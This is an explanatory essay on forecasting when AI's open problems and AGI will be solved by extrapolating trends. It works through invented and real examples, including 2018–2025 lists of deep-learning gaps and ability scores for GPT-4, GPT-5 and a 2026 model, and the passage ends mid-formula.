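# Forecasting when AI's open problems will be solved by extending trends

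## How a trend line turns unsolved problems into a date

Trend extrapolation means measuring how a quantity has changed and assuming it will keep changing in the same way. Demographers, engineers and sales planners use it to make forecasts. So do people who want to know when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do things it cannot do today, and ultimately when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of mental work people do. The predicted date for AGI depends on how it is defined, which varies between sources.

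The simplest way to forecast from a past trend is naive extrapolation, which extends the trend without modelling its causes. In AI, the method can be applied to known gaps, which are things that people can do, that current AI systems cannot, and that researchers have named as missing. Researchers keep closing such gaps, so a forecaster can count how many closed over some period, work out a yearly rate and extend it until none remain. For known gaps in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, the answer easily comes to about fifteen years. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions behind it.

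### From a list to a date

The forecaster starts with a list of unsolved problems. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes one that six early-career researchers were writing. It covered the "core open problems" of AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. Karnofsky's impression was that the number of problems was not clearly very large, but that there might well be many that nobody in the group had thought of. Every such list has this weakness, because it can include only the problems somebody has noticed.

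The forecaster also has to decide when a problem counts as solved. *Four of Mitchell's open problems are closed* (2025) scores nine questions that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed in 2006, and counts a problem as solved once the field has gone from having no working system to having practical ones. A stricter rule would count fewer problems as solved, which would make the forecast date later.

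The forecaster next needs a measure of progress. Counting solved problems is the crudest option, because the count stays the same for years and then jumps. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems, can show smaller steps, because scores can rise a little with every new model. But benchmarks eventually reach saturation, when the best systems all score so high that researchers can no longer tell them apart by their scores.

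In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure this with an index. They divide the difference between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the expected statistical error in that difference to get R. The index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the leaders' scores get closer. Suppose the best model scores 90%, the fifth-best 80%, and the expected error is 5 points. R is then 2 and the index about 0.02, so the benchmark still separates the leaders. If the fifth-best model improves to 88%, the index rises above 0.8. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. They use a separate term, stagnation, for a tie among the leaders well below the maximum score, which a new kind of model may later break.

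Once a benchmark is saturated, forecasters can't use it to track further progress. Whether AI has closed the gap that the benchmark was meant to measure depends on how well its tasks represented the ability people cared about.

Most forecasters put calendar time on the horizontal axis, but they could plot progress against effort instead. In manufacturing, a generalised Moore's law has costs falling by a fixed percentage each year, while Wright's law has them falling as the total number of units an industry has ever made grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two on historical data and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. For AI, the choice would start to matter if spending and computing, which have grown quickly, began to grow at a different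 pace.

If progress looks like a straight line, the forecaster divides the remaining distance by the yearly rate to get the number of years left. If a quantity grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, it is easier to use its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large. Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years is the same as growth of about 40% a year. At that pace, a quantity that must become 64 times larger needs six doublings, which would take twelve years.

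### An example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose researchers listed ten gaps ten years ago and four have since closed. The field has closed 0.4 gaps a year. At that rate, the remaining six will take another 15 years to close (6 ÷ 0.4).

The table keeps the same history and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about the open gaps | Years until none is left |
|---|---|
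| The field closes 0.4 a year, as before | 15 |
| Each has the same constant chance of closing, about 5% a year, independently of the others | 43 (median) |
| A single discovery will close all six, and has a 5% chance of arriving each year | 14 (median) |
| The closing rate starts at 0.4 a year and doubles every five years | 8 |
| The field closes 0.4 a year and finds 0.2 new ones | 30 |
| The field closes 0.4 a year and finds 0.4 new ones | Never |

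The 43-year figure assumes that an open gap has the same chance of closing every year. If four gaps in ten closed within a decade, a typical gap had a 60% chance of staying open that long, which corresponds to about a 5% chance of closing each year. The probability that any one gap has closed after t years is then 1 − 0.6^(t/10), and the probability that all six have closed is that value raised to the sixth power. This probability reaches one half at about 43 years. At year fifteen, when the straight line reaches zero, the chance that all six have closed is only about 2%, and on average about three are still open.

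The two dates differ because the two methods treat the end of the list differently. On the straight line, the field closes 0.4 gaps a year however few remain, as if everyone who finished one problem immediately moved to the next and sped it up. If each gap instead has a constant chance of closing each year, about 0.3 gaps close a year when six are open, but only 0.05 when one is left, so the last gap takes some twenty years on average. Progress on real lists may slow even more, because the problems solved first were probably the easier ones.

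All this treats the gaps as separate problems. Karnofsky thought that many of the core open problems might have overlapping solutions, and that continued improvement of deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI, might solve many of them. In the extreme case, where one discovery solves them all, the forecaster waits for one event instead of six, and the median drops from 43 years to 14. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, a 2019 interview, gives the opposite view. Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, listed memory, transfer of learning between tasks, the move from simulation to the physical world, and the huge number of examples that systems needed. Each seemed to require a good deal of its own research, and Gleave could not see one simple trick solving them all, though much more computing might help. The two views imply very different dates for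 the same list of problems, and a forecaster can't choose between them by counting how many have been solved.

The wait is shorter if progress accelerates. If the field solves 0.4 problems a year today and that rate doubles every five years, it will solve the remaining six in about eight years. The estimate also depends on when the doubling began. If the rate was already doubling during the past decade, then 0.4 was the decade's average, today's rate is nearer 0.74, and the field will solve the remaining six in about five and a half years.

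New gaps move the forecast date later. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, argues that some problems emerge only gradually, because people cannot see the later difficulties until they have dealt with the earlier ones. In one of its examples, researchers needed drugs that attacked cancer cells before they could learn that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, which showed them that cancer is many diseases. The essay also doubts that AGI was near, and much of its evidence about particular systems is now dated, but the mechanism is general. If the field finds 0.2 new gaps a year, the list shrinks by a net of only 0.2 a year and takes thirty years to empty.

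If new gaps appear at 0.4 a year, as fast as old ones close, the list always has six items. A forecaster who looks only at how fast old gaps close will divide 6 by 0.4 and predict fifteen years, and another who repeats the calculation a decade later will also predict fifteen years. Forecasts of AGI have shown a similar pattern. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe a "moving horizon", in which forecasters have tended to place AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were asked. They add that the finding comes from a limited set of predictions. Undiscovered gaps are only one possible cause, and the horizon has not been perfectly fixed, since surveys in recent years have moved towards earlier dates.

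Even a forecaster who is sure the trend is linear has only four events from which to estimate its slope. If gaps close at random around a constant rate, four closings in ten years are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate between 0.11 and 1.02 a year. At those rates, the six remaining gaps would take between 6 and 55 years to close. Every finite date in the table falls inside that range.

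### Why early data fit more than one curve

A longer record with more data points would narrow that range. It would do much less to show which kind of curve the forecaster is looking at. The usual rival to exponential growth is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as an equation for the speed of growth:

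y′ = k · (1 − y/L) · y

Here y is the quantity, k its initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and the equation reduces to y′ = k·y, which is exponential growth. As y approaches L, the factor falls towards zero and growth slows to a stop. Growth is fastest at the turning point, where y is half of L.

By this equation, an exponential that starts out with the logistic curve exceeds it by a factor of 1/(1 − y/L). The exponential is about 5% too high when the quantity reaches 5% of its ceiling, and 11% too high at 10%. Few measures of AI progress are accurate enough to show such a difference, and a forecaster who fits an exponential to the data will hide part of it by choosing a slightly lower growth rate. At half the ceiling, the original exponential is too high by a factor of two. Growing from 10% of the ceiling to half takes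 only about three of the initial doubling times. Over a short enough period, a straight line is also close to both curves. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), which fits models of population growth, notes that an exponential is roughly linear in its early stage.

Sandberg and colleagues note that early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate k but very little about the ceiling L, because growth has hardly begun to slow. They ran a small test with a true logistic curve whose ceiling was 1. They took five measurements from before the turning point, added random error, and estimated the ceiling, repeating this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88. When they supplied the true growth rate, the average was 1.04, which suggests that outside knowledge about the process helps. But the test makes the method look better than it is,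 because they gave the procedure a range of 0 to 2 for the ceiling in advance, with the right answer at its midpoint. They also warn that the uncertainty in any single run is far larger than the averages suggest.

Their other example doesn't depend on random error. Suppose the brake has no effect until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Below that point, curves with different ceilings follow the same exponential, so even perfect measurements can't distinguish them. A technology that spreads first among enthusiasts and later among everyone else could behave this way, since data on the enthusiasts contain no information about everyone else.

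Logistic curves allow for the fact that growth eventually stops, but they have a poor forecasting record. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted curves tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at roughly twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Later forecasters repeatedly announced that the peak was imminent, while production kept rising. In July 2020, a published logistic model predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections in total worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote a little over a year later, the count was at least ten times that. Forecasts from the same kind of data have erred in both directions, because exponential curves overshoot once a limit begins to act and logistic curves tend to predict the limit too early.

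An S-curve is easier to extend when its ceiling is known in advance. A percentage score on a benchmark cannot exceed 100, so once it passes a third or a half of that, a forecaster has some basis for dating the rest, provided the curve is roughly symmetrical. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting theory and practice, describes tables that give the uncertainty in each of the curve's parameters, based on how much of the curve the data cover and how large the errors are. But this predicts only when models will max out the benchmark. Other quantities have no natural maximum, such as the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which the organisation METR measures. People can therefore fit both exponential and logistic curves to METR's data and disagree about the future.

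### The case for extrapolating anyway

Trend lines are uncertain, but they have some advantages over expert opinion, which is usually the alternative in practice. Their assumptions are explicit, so a critic who doubts the fifteen-year estimate can change the list of problems, the rate or the assumption of a steady pace and recompute the date. Anyone can also score the forecast afterwards, which is uncommon for long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that studied how accurate such forecasts have been, found that forecasters seldom put numbers on their confidence and that in most cases there was no baseline method to compare them with. A naive extrapolation can serve as that baseline and show whether an expert's detailed theory of AI progress produces better forecasts.

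The strongest evidence that trends can support a forecast comes from outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected historical costs for 53 technologies, from chemicals to solar panels. For each past year, they used only the data up to that year, estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes and extended it. They made more than 6,000 forecasts this way, at horizons of up to twenty years, and compared them with the actual costs. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year cost changes by its usual percentage plus a random shock, and the shocks add up.

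Such a model gives an error bar as well as a date. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the expected squared error grows roughly as τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term reflects accumulating shocks, and the second reflects uncertainty about the trend itself. The second term is larger when the forecast covers more years than the data. With ten years of data, a forecast fifteen years ahead has a typical error nearly six times that of a forecast for next year. The observed errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction up to eleven years ahead, though progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons.

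Some of the trends lasted for decades. Solar modules cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of more than 2,000 after adjusting for inflation. From 1980 onwards, the price fell by about 10% a year. Trends also broke occasionally. Farmer and Lafond argue that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting hopeless, and their error figures already include them.

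This evidence is of limited use for AI, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond tested only technologies whose costs had fallen to a statistically significant degree over the whole record. They excluded thirteen others, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, but a forecaster in the early years of those industries would not have known to leave them out. Second, open problems have no common unit comparable to the cost of a watt, which means the same thing in 1980 and in 2010. One problem may be a hundred times harder than the next, and the person who draws up the list decides how finely to divide it. The results therefore support extending the trend of a well-measured quantity much more than they support extending a count of open problems.

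### What the method takes for granted

RAND's review covers extrapolation in AI. Language models drafted most of its text, and researchers directed the work and checked the claims against the sources. Sarma and colleagues credit extrapolation with relying on observable data, and note that a forecaster can check whether several independent trends agree. Its central assumption is that trends will continue, so it doesn't account for breakthroughs or plateaus, the events that would change the date most.

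The method also assumes that the forecaster's measure tracks the ability being forecast. Sarma and colleagues regard the link between benchmark scores and general intelligence as unclear. They expect it to weaken as benchmarks are used, because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people adopt it as a target. The trend line rises faster than the ability it represents if developers competing on a benchmark tune their models to its format, or if the test questions get into the training data, so that a model has in effect seen the answers.

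A trend may also hold for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Moore's law is the standard example of successful extrapolation, yet Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip makers planned their research around the curve because they expected competitors to keep pace with it. Forecasts about AI can work similarly by attracting money and talent, which makes a trend line's past accuracy harder to interpret.

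Nobody can yet check the method against the arrival of AGI, since none of the dates forecast for it have passed, and success with short-term questions may not carry over. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates as a fairly robust signal and any specific year as a weak one. Narrower forecasts offer a better test, because many of the dates people predicted for machines to recognise speech, drive cars and prove theorems have passed. The cases below test the assumptions behind the trend line one by one, starting with the list of unsolved problems.

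## Lists of missing abilities and what became of them

Between 2016 and 2025, researchers made several lists of things that AI systems could not do, and enough time has passed to check them. This check tests the first two steps of a straight-line forecast, which are listing the gaps and deciding when each has closed.

### The unpublished list of 2016

The core open problems that Karnofsky described came out of long conversations with the researchers Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Three others joined later. Karnofsky did not publish the list, so outsiders can't score it problem by problem. But he published some judgements about it, and those have held up fairly well.

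Karnofsky thought that none of the problems clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or further study of the human brain. Deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, might in his view be enough for AI to outperform people in a large number of fields. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) class the pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, as a shift that reshaped the field. They count the first reasoning models, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering, as a smaller breakthrough. By their classification, one of these later advances was roughly the size Karnofsky had in mind and the other was smaller.

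Karnofsky also gave unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) as an example of a problem that might prove very hard and slow the whole field down. It did not slow the field down. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which needs no labels.

These judgements were so cautious that they would have been hard to get wrong. A claim that problems do not clearly need decades would still have held if progress over the ten years had been much slower. Karnofsky gave one firm number, a chance of at least 10% that AI would bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within 20 years, a period that runs until 2036.

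### Twelve gaps from 2018 and 2019

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, listed ten concerns and argued that deep learning would need other techniques alongside it to reach AGI. A year later, Gleave gave AI Impacts the four roadblocks described earlier. Both lists include the need for huge amounts of data and poor transfer between tasks, so together they contain twelve separate gaps.

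| Gap | Named in | Verdict, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | 2018, 2019 | Partly closed |
| Transfers little from one task to another | 2018, 2019 | Partly closed |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | 2018 | Closed |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | 2018 | Closed |
| Is not transparent | 2018 | Partly closed |
| Does not combine well with prior knowledge | 2018 | Partly closed |
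| Cannot tell causation from correlation | 2018 | Partly closed |
| Assumes a stable world | 2018 | Open |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | 2018 | Open |
| Is hard to engineer with | 2018 | Open |
| Lacks a good form of memory | 2019 | Partly closed |
| Carries little over from simulation to real robots | 2019 | Open |

Much of the evidence for these verdicts comes from two sources. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) grades OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on ten mental abilities. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) collects results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

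Both closed gaps concern language. Marcus objected that neural networks treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words, although sentences have clauses inside clauses, and that networks struggled to infer what a text implied without stating it. GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing, for common sense, and for working out what other people know. It still has no built-in sentence trees, so Marcus's point about the mechanism arguably stands, even though the gap in ability has closed on these tests.

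The data problem has been partly solved. Marcus made up the word "schmister", meaning a sister over 10 but under 21, and noted that anyone who hears the definition once can say whether they have any. Deep learning had no way to learn from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands to billions of examples. Today a language model can use a new word that a user defines in a prompt. Models can also pick up unfamiliar tasks quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in game-like environments without telling them the goal or the rules, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But training such a model still takes an enormous amount of text. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole internet.

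Marcus's evidence on transfer came from small changes to familiar tasks. A system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. The average accuracy of sixteen question-answering models dropped from 75% to 36% when researchers added irrelevant sentences to the passages. Khoja and Hiscott report that models still had similar trouble in 2025, doing far worse on puzzles from an earlier ARC-AGI test when an engineer enlarged them without changing their logic.

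Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose very quickly. In spring 2026, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A few months later Astra scored 62.7%. Extending the spring scores in a straight line would not have predicted this. The gap has not closed everywhere, though. Astra did less well on messier work, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to real office processes.

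Marcus also complained that engineers had no good way to give a network knowledge that people already have, such as the laws of physics. GPT-5 earned nine points out of ten for general knowledge, which it had absorbed in training. Models of its generation were much weaker on how objects behave. Khoja and Hiscott cite IntPhys 2, a test in which models judge whether the events in a video are physically possible. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

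Whether AI has overcome its problem with causation depends on how the complaint is worded. No statistical method can tell from observation alone which of two correlated things causes the other unless it makes further assumptions. Arizona State University's *Deep Learning* (2022), a set of lecture slides on Marcus's list, asks how many of the concerns also apply to machine learning outside deep learning, and this one does. If the complaint is that deep learning cannot inherently separate cause from correlation, it will probably always be true. If it is that AI systems can't work out causes, Astra has partly answered it, because ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to act, watch what happens and build a model of how its surroundings work. Astra did this only in small artificial worlds.

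Transparency has improved in that models can now write down their reasoning. ARC Prize studied why GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed by reviewing this reasoning alongside 160 replays. The networks of 2018 produced no comparable record. However, the written reasoning is also an output of the network, and it may leave out what determined the answer.

The evidence on engineering is less encouraging. Marcus worried that a system that works in one setting may not work in the next, which makes it hard to build dependable products. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the software around the model. It scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to connect models to the test, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

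People still can't fully trust the answers either. SimpleQA tests models on very specific factual questions, and a good model should decline to answer when it can't answer correctly. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions, while Anthropic's models did this much less often. Astra is also less reliable on long tasks. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Astra could work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

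The verdict on robots is the least certain of the twelve. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) mentions that frontier models could not make a sandwich in spring 2026, but that is evidence about household skills in general. Gleave complained more narrowly that moving from simulation to the physical world barely worked, and a robot could have overcome that problem and still be unable to make a sandwich.

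The last two gaps, memory and the assumption of a stable world, are closely related. A current model can make good use of a long document in its context, the text available to it while it answers. But its parameters stop changing when training ends, so it has no lasting way to adapt to distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it receives in use.

### How the scoring rule changes the date

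These verdicts are enough for a straight-line forecast. Marcus's list is about nine years old. If only the two closed gaps count, the field has closed 0.22 gaps a year, and the remaining ten will take 45 years. If the six partly closed gaps also count, the rate is 0.89 a year, and the remaining four will take four and a half years. Counting each partly closed gap as half closed gives about thirteen years.

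The three calculations use the same evidence and differ only in their treatment of the partly closed gaps, which changes the answer by a factor of ten. The fifteen-year figure from the invented example falls well inside this range, but so would almost any other date people have proposed.

Critics and enthusiasts also tend to score predictions by different rules. In 2025, Marcus looked back on *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a later essay that made related arguments. He judged that it had been right in most respects, including the continued trouble with reasoning and hallucination, but conceded that it had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research might work. A reader who scores by what systems can do on tests would give the essay a lower mark. Both judgments are consistent with the facts, because systems can improve a great deal at reasoning and still have trouble with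 it.

### Forty limitations and five disagreements

Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to find out why experts disagreed so much about the remaining gaps. In 2019 and early 2020, Cremer interviewed 25 people, including machine learning researchers, philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists. The questions included what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper.

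The interviewees named 40 limitations. Cremer kept their own terms, even where two people might have been describing the same problem, and published the list in 2021 as a temporary best estimate. The true number might be much smaller because of overlaps, or larger because of limitations nobody had yet noticed. Gleave named four roadblocks for the same technology in the same period. The difference comes mostly from how finely people divide the problem.

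Cremer then looked for questions that optimists and pessimists both relied on but answered differently, and found five:

- whether neural networks form abstract concepts
- whether their success on test data is a reason to expect broader generalisation
- whether deep learning can build compact models that explain causes
- whether long-range planning will emerge if a system trains in a complex enough environment
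- whether a system has to learn by intervening in the real world, and whether deep learning can support that

These questions reflected a broader disagreement. Optimists thought the field might already have all the basic ideas it needed, and that skills such as reasoning and planning could appear as researchers added data and computing power. Pessimists thought the field still lacked essential insights and had already achieved its easiest successes.

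Events since the interviews partly support both sides. GPT-4 was far larger than any language model at the time of the interviews, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, so scale had not been enough. GPT-5 scored seven, after the arrival of reasoning models, which Khoja and Hiscott count as a breakthrough rather than routine engineering. But the breakthrough came quickly and from within deep learning, as the optimists had expected. Other limitations disappeared more easily. One of the forty was that systems could not construct and take apart sentences by grammatical rules, and few people would list that now.

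### A score for the distance to AGI

*A Definition of AGI* measures AI on a scale instead of listing complaints. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. To decide which abilities to include, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities, assign ten points to each, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people.

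The table shows their scores. The last column extends each ability separately, from its gain between the two models.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Years after GPT-5 until full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Reached |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Reached |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Never |
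| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Never |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **3.4** |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 2.4 years later. The total rose 30 points in that time, or 12.5 a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take almost three and a half years, and the total would reach 100% in early 2029.

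Khoja, who worked on the definition, went through the missing abilities one at a time with Hiscott to assess what each would require. They concluded that ordinary research and engineering would probably deal with all of them except long-term memory storage, which needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. The 50% date is close to the straight line's, which passes 95% in the second half of 2028. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because Khoja knew the two scores and almost certainly took them into account.

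### What the average hides

The total can reach 100% only if every ability reaches ten points. According to the table, three abilities did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If each ability continued at its own pace and stopped at ten, the total would be about 74% on the day the overall trend line reaches 100%, and it would never rise above 77%.

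Part of the problem is that the total rose through gains that can't happen again. Reading, writing and mathematics supplied ten of the thirty points and have now reached their maximum scores. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, would add no points. Another ten came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because the version tested couldn't process images or sound. For the total to keep rising at the same rate, the abilities that have improved slowly must speed up just as the fast ones reach their maximum.

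An ability that has stayed at zero may still improve. Reasoning was also at zero in 2023, and anyone who had extended its line then would have predicted no progress, but it gained seven points in 2.4 years. A flat record shows that no method has worked yet, which is weak evidence about when one will. The separate lines are therefore no more reliable than the overall one, but they show that a date in early 2029 depends on a discovery in memory that nobody can predict from the trend.

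An average also lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% but zero for long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness. They compare the mind to an engine, in which the weakest part limits the power of the whole, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

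*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the scores. It uses the generalised mean, which for ten scores x₁ to x₁₀ is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The proposal combines the ten scores using a generalized mean with an exponent p. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of all the scores multiplied together, which is zero if any score is zero. By combining the results for a range of values of p, the proposal puts GPT-5 at about 24%. It starts from a total of 58%, which comes from an earlier version of the definition.

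Setting p to one half barely delays the forecast. GPT-4 scores 15% and GPT-5 scores 49%, and the line reaches 100% in about 3.6 years. With the geometric mean, both models score zero, so the scores show no progress and there is no date to forecast. The geometric mean understates progress, since GPT-5 can plainly do more than GPT-4. But if AGI requires all ten abilities, the geometric mean describes the distance to AGI better than the average does.

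Nobody has published a later score to check the line against. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to beat 57%, especially on memory, if it ran in software that let it work as an agent, but he gave no figure. The line implies about 70% for a model released at the same time as Astra.

### Has the memory gap closed?

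Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. Researchers also call it continual learning, because a person keeps learning at work while a model stops learning when training ends. Khoja and Hiscott consider it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps.

Whether the problem is still open depends on what counts as memory. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 using software that carried its reasoning from one request to the next and compressed its earlier findings. Wu (2026) says in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that the lower score of 62.7% is closer to the ability of the model alone, while the higher score describes a whole system tuned for the purpose. Wu considers both scores legitimate because people rarely use an AI system without memory, tools and other software.

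Hendrycks and colleagues take a stricter view in their discussion. They call it a "capability contortion" when developers use a very long context to make up for the lack of stored memory, and they argue that this becomes too expensive and unreliable for work that builds up over days or weeks. One remedy they suggest is an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. But their test questions test only behaviour, such as recalling a grocery list or the name of someone the system met the day before. A model with a well-organised file of notes could answer them without any change to its weights. Forecasters who rely on the test questions might therefore soon count the gap as closed, even though the same system could fall short of the discussion's stricter standard for years.

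Astra fails the stricter version in any case. Huxiu notes that the model invented its own notation while exploring unfamiliar environments more efficiently than the median person, but lost it when the task ended. Forrester had published three criteria for AGI in August 2025, one of which was that a system teaches itself new skills. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026) makes the same observation as Huxiu but concludes that learning within a single session is just enough to meet that criterion.

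The same thing happened with AGI itself in September 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to the AGI era after the release of Astra, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced a few days later that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first systems to master language, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. ARC Prize said that saturating its ARC-AGI-3 test, on which Astra had its most striking result, does not prove AGI.

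Some of the disagreement comes from people changing tests. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but when Huang made the announcement, Marcus referred to ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Under their test, a system that completes eight of the tasks would provide strong evidence of general intelligence. Forrester complains that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to the ability of an ordinary person. A forecaster can avoid changing tests by writing one down before the result is known and keeping to it. Forrester did this, but its criteria were loose enough to leave the verdict to its own judgement.

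### Old gaps under new names

Hendrycks and colleagues name five barriers to a full score in 2025: abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, memory for spatial navigation, hallucinations and continual learning. Four of these are versions of older complaints about AI.

Long contexts solved the easier part of Gleave's memory problem, and continual learning is the part that remained. Marcus raised the same problem when he objected that deep learning assumes a stable world. Hallucination is a new form of the concern that people can't fully trust the answers. In 2018 the concern was mostly that an image classifier might mislabel a picture, and now it is that a fluent model may invent a fact. Reliability, the wider term, has a similar history. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, reliability would be the most likely reason.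 Marcus included intuitive physics in prior knowledge, and Cremer's five disagreements included one about explanatory models of that kind and another about abstraction.

The lists of 2018 and 2019 include neither spatial navigation memory nor visual reasoning, and GPT-5 received no points in the latter. Marcus's paper opens with a remark by the researcher François Chollet that deep learning had transformed vision and speech and was already seeing diminishing returns there. At the time, vision mainly meant recognising what was in a picture. Once systems could do that, researchers began testing them on mentally rotating shapes, reading diagrams and finding a route through a room, and found that they could not do these things.

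At least one problem, slowness, is partly a side effect of solving another. Reasoning models improved on hard questions by working for longer, and GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its thinking mode, and Khoja and Hiscott add that it sometimes reasons at length about simple tasks.

Other items left the list unsolved. The 2025 scale has no points for transparency or ease of engineering, because it measures what a mind can do and these are properties of the technology. It also doesn't measure how much data a system needed for training. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills, so robotics is missing too. All four gaps are still at least partly open. Anyone who assumes that every item on the 2018 list but not the 2025 one has been solved will overestimate how fast the field closes gaps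 and predict too early a date.

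## Estimates of how far the field has come

A forecaster can avoid listing gaps by asking researchers what fraction of the way to human ability their field has covered. Robin Hanson tried this in 2012 in *AI Progress Estimate*. Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, was attending a conference on probability methods in AI. He guessed that work on those methods had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in the previous twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. Others there with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

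If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same pace, the whole distance takes T/f years. The time left is therefore

T/f − T

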